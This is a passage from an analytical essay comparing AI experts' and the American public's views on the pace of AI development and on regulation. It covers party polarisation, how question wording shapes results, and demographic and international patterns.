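| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

Experts and the public are far apart on AI's overall benefits and on jobs, but close on bias, false information and distrust of companies.

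Experts and the public differ widely on average over whether AI is more exciting or more worrying, but neither group is polarised. In each, 38 per cent chose neither side. If those people count as the middle, the three-answer formula gives similar scores of 0.52 for the experts and 0.46 for the public, both below the 0.67 for an even split across the three answers.

Experts also differ by gender. Among the men, 63 per cent expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36 per cent of the women did, which is closer to the public's figure than to the men's. Since the overall figure for experts was 56 per cent, about three quarters of them must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent, so the gender balance explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

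The agreement on regulation doesn't necessarily mean that either group wants AI development to slow down. Pew asked whether government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI, and someone could answer "not far enough" because they want stricter privacy law or clearer liability. Pew also ran the survey about two years before the 2026 calls for pacing.

### Positive, sceptical or ambivalent

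When people are asked whether they are more excited or more concerned about AI, those who see great benefits and great dangers end up in the middle, along with those who see little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this by measuring perceived risk and perceived benefit separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, found through the corresponding authors of journal articles, and compared them with a public sample. About 8 per cent of the scientists invited replied, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

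Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of answers. Software estimates how large the groups are and where their averages lie, choosing the values that make the actual answers most probable. It then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. For someone with risk score $r$ and benefit score $b$, the probability of belonging to group $k$ is

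$$\Pr(k \mid r,b)=\frac{\pi_k\, f_k(r,b)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, f_j(r,b)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the population and $f_k$ describes how its members' answers scatter around their average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group averages 6 for risk and 6 for benefit on a seven-point scale, while another averages 6 for risk and 2 for benefit. If the groups are equally large and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, a person who answers 6 for risk and 5 for benefit is about 55 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. The researchers choose how many groups to allow and what to call them, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

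| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (high benefit, low risk) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high benefit, high risk) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical (low benefit, high risk) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (roughly, middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive, but also almost twice as likely to be ambivalent, which was their most common profile. The two profiles with high perceived risk contain 50 per cent of the scientists and 47 per cent of the public, while the two with high perceived benefit contain 62 per cent of the scientists and only 26 per cent of the public. On these figures, experts and the public disagree mainly about how much good AI will do, and hardly at all about whether it is dangerous.

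### A gloomier group of practitioners

Experts are not always optimistic about AI, even when they are more optimistic than the public. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, in 2025. Among the experts, 33 per cent viewed AI's long-term effect on society favourably and 51 per cent negatively, compared with 10 per cent and 77 per cent of the public.

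The practitioners were 23 points more hopeful than the public in the same survey but 23 points less hopeful than Pew's experts, though both groups can fairly be called experts. The questions differed between the two surveys, and Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong feelings. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Their survey is better evidence that the gap between experts and the public exists outside the United States than of its size.

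It also reverses University College London's finding that researchers are stricter than the public about training data. Here, 90 per cent of the public opposed training on publicly available data without explicit consent, compared with 64 per cent of practitioners. The "don't know" answers in the British poll may partly explain the reversal. Public opinion on training data evidently depends a good deal on who is asked and which answers they are offered.

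### How much progress each group expects

Experts also expect faster progress in AI than the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares 1,334 of its staff with 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. In a follow-up survey in September the public's figure was 44 per cent. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28 per cent of theirs.

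Part of that last gap reflects the jobs people do, since a chatbot could take over less of a roofer's work than a programmer's. But American workers in computing, engineering and science expected only 33 per cent, and those who regularly use AI expected 40 per cent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. A technical job and regular AI use together therefore account for only about a quarter of the gap.

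Anthropic's staff are an extreme group, and the company profits when people expect a lot from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a broader panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel began in June 2025 and also includes "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. There too, the public expects slower progress than the experts do. Unlike answers to a question about excitement, these forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

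### Why people who expect less might still want it slower

In polls, more Americans want AI development to slow down than to speed up. This may be surprising, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, while many of those building it fear that it could destroy humanity.

The public expects less progress than Anthropic's staff do, but its answers still imply an economic boom by ordinary standards. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the same study, gives the economic growth that each group's answers imply for 2030. The median was 17.1 per cent for the staff and 5.4 per cent for the public, while the American economy grew by 2.2 per cent last year.

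How fast people want AI to progress also depends on what they think progress will bring. Someone who believes that each advance does more harm than good has a reason to want fewer advances, however many they expect. Some of the harms also need little further progress. A person who thinks AI can already fake a politician's voice, but will never find a cure for cancer, expects harms without the main benefit. There may be many such people. TecnoAndroid reports that between 19 and 40 per cent of Americans, depending on the task, think AI will never do some of the things Anthropic asked about. At most 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff thought so.

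People who expect little progress in AI may still expect it to be dangerous. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of American voters and AI experts in which both favoured regulation, but the voters thought society-wide risks were likelier and more serious. This would make sense if people worry more about who will use AI than about how capable it becomes. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 64 per cent feared job losses. The least common fear, at 27 per cent, was of a rogue AI destroying civilisation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

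### Does the public know too little?

Scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a new technology on ignorance, an explanation critics call the deficit model. O'Donovan and colleagues consider it flawed. Loakman and Lin are more sympathetic to it. They think the public needs to be better informed about AI, though they also want practitioners to listen more to people outside the industry.

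Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that 95 per cent of American adults have heard at least a little about AI. But a third of the public told Pew they weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them.

In Anthropic's study, staff and the public mostly agreed about what today's models can do but disagreed about the future. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. The agreement about current systems suggests that the gap does not come from not knowing what AI can do.

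Worry about AI does not reliably fall as knowledge rises. In Anthropic's larger survey, fear of job losses increased with education. Almost a third of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in other parts of the technology industry, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Education and a technology job are only rough stand-ins for knowledge of AI, but if ignorance were the main cause of worry, we would expect educated people and technology workers to be at least somewhat less worried.

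The best evidence for the deficit model comes from people who use AI. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56 per cent thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks Anthropic listed, compared with 28 per cent of those who had never tried it. The Decoder also reports that people who use AI daily at work worry much less about losing jobs to it. However, people who like AI are presumably more willing to use it, so they may have been hopeful before they used it. A much better test would give randomly chosen people good AI tools and training, then compare their views with those of a similar group without them.

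Anthropic's employees may well know something the public doesn't about how fast AI is improving, since they can often try unreleased models. Adopting the employees' forecasts would not necessarily make the public favor faster development. It might make people more worried, since in both of Anthropic's groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

### Do experts gain more?

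Three quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that AI jobs pay well and that practitioners who can build products faster may earn more or win promotion, while many other workers fear being replaced.

The contrast is sharpest at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's staff expected American unemployment, now 4.2 per cent, to exceed 12 per cent in 2030. Most American workers expected about 8 per cent or less. Yet 95 per cent of the staff thought their own company would have more employees within a year. The staff's two forecasts cover different periods, so both can be right. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the public expected real productivity gains along with some pain for workers in exposed jobs. Many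 may expect those gains to go to others.

Self-interest would also explain the pattern of concerns in Pew's survey. Experts and the public were equally worried about bias, which can hurt anyone, but the public was more than twice as likely to be highly concerned about job losses. If experts feel secure in their own jobs, they have less reason to worry about such losses.

But experts who expect to gain from AI personally don't always expect it to benefit society. Among the women in Pew's expert sample, 64 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally and 36 per cent expected it to benefit the country. So at least a quarter of them expected to benefit themselves but did not expect the country to. Half of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study took a negative view of the long-term effects of the technology they work on. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also worked for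 AI companies.

Among AI experts, 60 per cent of academics had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in the private sector. This fits the self-interest explanation, but people who distrust companies may also choose to stay in universities. Likewise, people who already expected great things of AI are more likely to have made a career of it. None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show how much having a stake in AI changed people's views.

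### Are they judging different things?

Perhaps experts are thinking about what AI could do, while the public is thinking about whether the people in charge of it will use it well. The public seems able to separate the two. About three quarters of respondents to Anthropic's larger survey rated AI at least as good as humans at research. But even for the tasks they thought AI was best at, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. People were still more willing to accept help with tasks they thought AI did well. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying the technology.

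The public's distrust extends to AI scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked American adults to rate the credibility, prudence and other qualities of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They rated AI scientists worst, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This complaint is about care rather than competence, so better benchmark results won't address it. Yam explains the gap similarly. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, people fear that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

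Distrust alone can't explain why experts are so much more hopeful than the public, because both groups share it. Pew found that 55 per cent of experts distrusted companies, compared with 59 per cent of the public, and just over half of experts had little or no confidence that government would regulate AI effectively. Distrust may matter more to people who expect little benefit in return for the risk, but Pew did not test that.

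Experts may also judge each application of AI separately, while much of the public judges AI as a whole. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts and members of the public rated 71 scenarios for the future of AI. The experts' ratings varied widely, and they rated many scenarios as useful, whereas the public rated most as fairly risky. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the experts also emphasised benefits more than hazards. People who judge AI as a whole are more likely to want all of it to slow down, because they have no favoured uses to exempt.

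Experts and the public can differ on the benefits they expect from AI without differing on policy. *What governs attitudes towards AI* (2022) surveyed American adults and technology workers, and found that the benefits people saw in AI influenced their views on using it but not on governing it. Cultural values, such as individualism and a general aversion to risk, also mattered. The finding about benefits would explain how Pew's experts could be three times as likely as the public to expect good things from AI, yet almost as likely to worry that regulation would be too weak. It also suggests that companies that advertise cures and time savings may attract customers without increasing support for lighter rules.

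## What the public wants and how party lines have formed

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for slower development, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults on the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64 per cent thought the pace was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans answered "too fast".

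The three-answer formula gives the whole sample a score of

$$P = 0.64 + 0.08 - (0.08 - 0.64)^2 \approx 0.41.$$

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 scored 0.73, above the 0.67 that an even spread over three answers would give. The comparison with the public is rough, because AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global progress they would prefer, while AP-NORC asked the public three years later to judge the pace in one country. Still, the difference is large, because researchers split almost evenly between faster and slower, while eight Americans think AI is moving too fast for every one who thinks it is moving too slowly.

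The 22-point gap between the parties reflects weak partisan sorting, because majorities of both parties are on the same side. On AP-NORC's figures, a randomly chosen Republican has a 52 per cent chance of agreeing with a random Democrat about whether AI is developing too fast, but only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with another random Republican, because Republicans are almost evenly split on the question.

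### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

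Overall concern about AI stayed flat after 2023 because a rise among Democrats offset a fall among Republicans. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. The Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 per cent. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican lead in concern at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, but the gap had closed by the summer of 2025.

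By autumn 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. AP-NORC found this, as did an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans considered AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Both polls' questions differ from Pew's, so the difference between their results and Pew's doesn't measure how far opinion has moved since 2025.

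Two questions that Pew repeated word for word give a better measure of the reversal. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61 and 74 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The obvious explanation is that people trust a government run by their own side, since Joe Biden was president at the time of the first survey and Donald Trump at the time of the second. But the parties also moved apart on whether American companies would develop AI responsibly, which the change of president less readily explains. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence that they would. Two years later the figures were 53 and 65 per cent.

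The gap between the parties showed no sign of widening further during 2026. In a panel survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 77 to 80 per cent, and the share of Republicans from 53 to 58. Both shifts are small enough to be chance.

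The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the panel can't show how people reacted to the breach or to the September calls for a slowdown. On a similar question, the October poll by ABC and its partners found support among 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, which suggests that the party gap on regulation changed little even after these events.

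### Why polls disagree about the party gap

Some polls suggest that AI is a rare point of agreement in American politics, and others that it is another partisan issue, but most of this conflict disappears when their questions are compared. The table adds two surveys to those above: a 2025 poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

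| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew, June 2025 |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | UMass Amherst, April 2025 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
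| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Very or extremely important that the US leads in AI | 34% | 54% | Pew, June 2026 |

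The gap between the parties tends to be wide where AI touches something they already fought over, such as inequality, regulation of business or rivalry with China. AP-NORC found the same when it asked about government priorities. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers, with little difference between the parties. Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with other countries. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes a similar process among state legislators, who cooperated on AI at first but did so less as it became tied to issues already associated with one party or the other. The extinction question fits this pattern less well, because Democrats are much more likely to rate the risk as high even though the parties have no history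 of disagreement about it.

Eichen and colleagues also found that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation, although their own figures show a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. Both results can be true because the finding of no effect accounts for race, education, gender, income, age and, most importantly here, ideology. In a hypothetical example, suppose 70 per cent of liberals and 50 per cent of conservatives want strict regulation, whichever party they belong to, and four in five Democrats are liberal and four in five Republicans conservative. Then 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans will want it, the same as the published percentages, even though party membership has no influence of its own. The study is therefore evidence about why the parties differ in 2025.

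CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, concludes that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". This need not contradict the 22-point party gap AP-NORC found a week later, because CBS was describing optimism and pessimism about what AI will do, and Pew had found the parties level on general mood a year earlier. A gap of 16 or 22 points is also modest by the standards of American politics. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* understates the party gap in Annenberg's spring survey by describing it as almost nothing, since 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans in that survey want more regulation, a difference of 24 points.

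### What the wording does

Three polls in 2026 each found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The share was 6 in 10 registered voters in a January Fox News poll that asked about the use of AI, 63 per cent in a February Pew poll, and 71 per cent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Americans held this view well before the heads of the AI companies adopted it.

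The share saying "too fast" is the same to within a point in both polls, but the other answers vary more. Pew reported that 16 per cent were "not sure" and only 2 per cent said "too slowly", where AP-NORC found 8. If we count the unsure as the middle, the polarisation score is about 0.28 for Pew's figures and 0.41 for AP-NORC's. Nearly all of that difference comes from the six-point gap in "too slowly" answers.

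Leaving out middle answers has a bigger effect. In February, Pew asked whether AI would affect society positively or negatively over 20 years, and let people answer "equally" or "not sure". Forty per cent chose negative and 16 per cent positive, for a score of about 0.50. ABC and its partners reported 57 per cent calling AI bad for society and 42 per cent calling it good, with almost no one in between. That scores 0.97, which makes the public look deeply divided even though most people held a mild view. Only 17 per cent thought AI extremely bad and 2 per cent extremely good.

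Measured trust in the parties also depends on whether a poll offers "neither" as an answer. In April 2026 Fox News asked which party would handle AI better, and 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans. Among Republicans, 84 per cent chose their own party. When AP-NORC let people answer "neither", 39 per cent did so, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats preferred their own party. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

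#### Careful, or ahead of China

Questions that mention China ask people to weigh two things they may want at once. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. The question describes restraint favourably, since few people would choose carelessness, and it omits the possible drawbacks of care. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a similar result from the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 per cent preferred speed despite mistakes.

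Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even when told that this might let China take the lead. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

CBS found that most people want AI development to slow down and also want the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or the American lead is big enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. Amodei's plan for pacing depends on much the same hope. In Pew's June survey, however, only 12 per cent of Americans thought their country was ahead, while 36 per cent thought China was.

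Very few of CBS's respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Citing polls in which people say AI is moving "too fast" as support for the prohibition on superintelligence proposed in 2025 therefore overstates what those polls show, though CBS did not ask about superintelligence in particular.

#### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path", commissioned some of the earliest polls on how fast AI should develop. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72 per cent of voters in the institute's 2023 YouGov survey wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Pollsters without a position on AI have since found similar figures, so the institute's views don't seem to have distorted the results much.

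The institute's June 2024 poll is more open to criticism. TIME reported that 75 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few voters would reject. Another question described the cautious option as using America's lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and tests. Only 50 per cent supported that, against 23 per cent who wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China. Support for caution was about a third lower when caution meant preventing something people might want. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, said that voters overwhelmingly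 choose the third path, development with guardrails, when a pollster presents it.

Sponsors who dislike AI can still produce survey results that help the accelerationists. The Institute for Family Studies has publicly warned against letting federal law override state AI laws. For its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed respondents statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. Thirty-five per cent agreed with David Sacks's statement that the country must do everything it can to help its AI companies win and must remove red tape, while 21 per cent disagreed. That is far more support than the 2 to 8 per cent who think AI is developing too slowly, probably because helping American companies win appeals to people more than speed for its own sake. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral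 obligation did worse, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing. Sam Altman's statement about faster scientific progress did better than either, with 38 per cent agreeing and 18 per cent disagreeing.

Asking who should regulate AI can also make voters look divided. Fox found them split between the industry (28 per cent), state governments (26), Congress (24) and the president (11), but the last three are all parts of government and together drew 61 per cent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that when the University of Georgia asked 1,000 likely voters in the state to choose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves, nearly seven in ten chose more government regulation, as did 61 per cent of Republicans.

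### Do voters follow their leaders?

Trump opposes a general slowdown, and his supporters worry less about AI than other people do. They may take their view from him. Political scientists call it a party cue when a voter who knows little about a policy adopts the position of a trusted politician.

Opinions about Trump's handling of AI divide by party. In the October poll, 92 per cent of Democrats disapproved, while 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement and 49 per cent of other Republicans approved. A random Democrat and a random Republican would agree on this only about a third of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the question about pace. Similarly, in Annenberg's spring survey, the party gap was 24 points on whether the government regulates AI too little but, according to ScienceBlog, 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI better than Trump.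 The gap on AI was still the smallest of any issue on which the survey compared Harris with Trump (on immigration it was 75).

Views of AI itself follow loyalty to Trump less closely. Fox found that 57 per cent of MAGA Republicans and 53 per cent of all Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI. If six in ten Republicans identify with MAGA, as in the October poll, about 47 per cent of the others had a favourable opinion. The two groups would then differ by 10 points on AI, compared with 31 points on Trump's performance. None of these findings establishes a cause. Trump may have persuaded his supporters, or people already relaxed about business and technology may be more likely to support him.

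Experiments can separate the two, because researchers decide at random who sees a message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest one on AI, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic statement by a fictitious politician who promised to promote AI and automation, others read a pessimistic one promising to protect workers from them, and others read a balanced one. In the control group, which read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7.

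The statements mostly persuaded people who had started out with the opposite view, whereas political messages usually polarise the public. Battiston and colleagues also invited everyone to sign one of three petitions. After the optimistic or balanced statement, a larger share of those willing to sign chose the balanced petition. Two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. The experiment shows that arguments alone move opinion on AI a little and briefly. Because the politician in it belonged to no party, it can't show how voters would respond if they knew that an argument came from their own side or the other.

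Toscano and Stone did name parties. They told each respondent about a local candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favoured Democratic candidates who would do the same. However, this tests whether a candidate's position on AI affects voting, not whether party affects opinions about AI, and what people tell a pollster is only a rough guide to how they will vote.

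Evidence from outside the AI debate suggests that party cues have modest effects on opinion. In experiments described by PoliSciData, researchers took 70 real news articles about political proposals and removed the party cues from one version of each. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues mostly made little difference to opinions, much less than in earlier experiments with artificial texts. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, add that the influence of cues varies dramatically between contexts, so an average effect may not apply to AI. However, when DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive.

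Party cues are a plausible but unproven cause of the gap on pace. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same proposal, such as a 90-day version of Amodei's waiting period, and tell a random third of them that Trump opposes it, another third that Democratic leaders support it, and the rest nothing. None of the studies above ran such an experiment.

### Jobs, age, sex and income

Fear of job losses helps explain why Americans are pessimistic about AI. In March 2026, seven in ten said AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS found that people who expect job losses are also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, though general pessimism could explain both answers.

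Worry about job losses explains less of the difference between the parties, because both share it. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, and want the government to protect workers. Democrats are more worried about their own jobs, however. Among employed people in Annenberg's survey, 50 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. Perhaps Democrats more often hold jobs that are exposed to AI, or perhaps people who already dislike AI expect worse from it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the politicians' statements changed people's views on policy but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs, which suggests that many people judge AI by its effect on the whole economy.

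Polls differ on whether older or younger people are more cautious about AI. In Fox's December 2025 poll, voters under 30 were more inclined to caution than those over 65. In its poll a month later, the over-65s were more likely to think AI was moving too fast. Only the December question mentioned China, which may have pushed older voters towards speed because they care far more about American leadership in AI. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of those aged 65 and over thought such leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. The Axios Harris question didn't mention China, and 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred getting AI right to getting it quickly, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z.

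The AP-NORC poll doesn't fit this explanation, because its question about pace didn't mention China either and people under 30 were still more concerned than those over 60. Young adults' views may have changed instead. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports rising worry and falling excitement among them. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 18- to 34-year-olds polled in August believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, a larger share than research on actual losses would suggest.

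Women are more cautious about AI than men in both Fox polls. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. In April, 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters.

Only a small part of the gap between the parties seems to come from Democrats being younger and more often female. In the October poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 and 53 per cent of those over 40 thought AI was bad for society. If people under 30 made up 20 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans (invented shares), and everyone else was over 40, age would account for about one point of the 16-point gap (8 per cent of 12 points). A difference in the proportion of women would add another point or so. The mix of ages and sexes also changes slowly, so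 by itself it can't explain how the parties swapped places within five years.

### Data centres and distrust of companies

Data centres, the large buildings full of chips that AI needs, have become the most unpopular thing about it. In the October poll, 66 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community, including 58 per cent of Republicans. The party gap was wider in Georgia, where 79 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans opposed further construction.

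Annenberg's panel shows that opposing local data centres is separable from wanting AI to slow down. People who want a slowdown might still welcome the opposition, since fewer data centres would mean slower training. Between early spring and midsummer 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent. It rose by 12.5 points among people interviewed both times, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so a change in who was interviewed doesn't explain the increase. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by a point or two, which could be chance. Heavy users of AI opposed data centres almost as often as people who never used it, 60 per cent against 64.

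Georgians who objected mainly cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. A new power source or a different site might satisfy them, but would not reassure someone who fears losing control of superintelligence. In the panel, opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the parties did not become more divided on the issue.

Distrust of companies probably has more to do with the demand for rules. CBS found that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own, and that more want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. ScienceBlog reports that in Annenberg's spring survey, even 43 per cent of those who expected AI to be very good for the country thought the government had regulated it too little. Since 2024, distrust of the companies has grown among Democrats and shrunk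 among Republicans, alongside the parties' reversal on AI generally. But Pew surveyed different people each time, so its results can't show whether losing faith in the companies made Democrats warier of AI or the other way round.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than most people. Pew's 2025 international survey, as Tech Brew summarises it, found that 34 per cent of people around the world were more concerned than excited and 42 per cent felt both equally. That June, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited.

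The publics of very different countries are closer together on policy, however. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between invented policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly. Respondents generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. They also tended to prefer international rules to national ones.

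The study included China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which makes it harder to dismiss caution about AI as a concern only of rich democracies. However, the policies in the study covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not the training of frontier models. A person in India who wants safe policing software might still want AI development to go as fast as possible.

Politics shapes opinion elsewhere too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that political orientation and age both influenced attitudes to regulation in a representative German survey from 2023. Politicians' statements had similar effects across the three countries that Battiston and colleagues studied, even though the countries have very different party systems.

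Many people want international rules for AI, but many also distrust the countries that would have to write them. Worldwide, 37 per cent of people trust the United States to regulate AI effectively and 48 per cent do not. Among Americans, 81 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of Democrats distrust China to regulate it. The parties differ more over the European Union, which 54 per cent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trust to regulate AI. Only 36 per cent of Democrats trust their own country to do so.

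## Why experts who hear each other's arguments still disagree

A survey can't show whether people would still disagree after a long and careful conversation with the other side. In theory, they shouldn't. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical assumptions must give an event the same probability once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how people should act when they disagree, calls the condition of identical starting assumptions problematic in practice.

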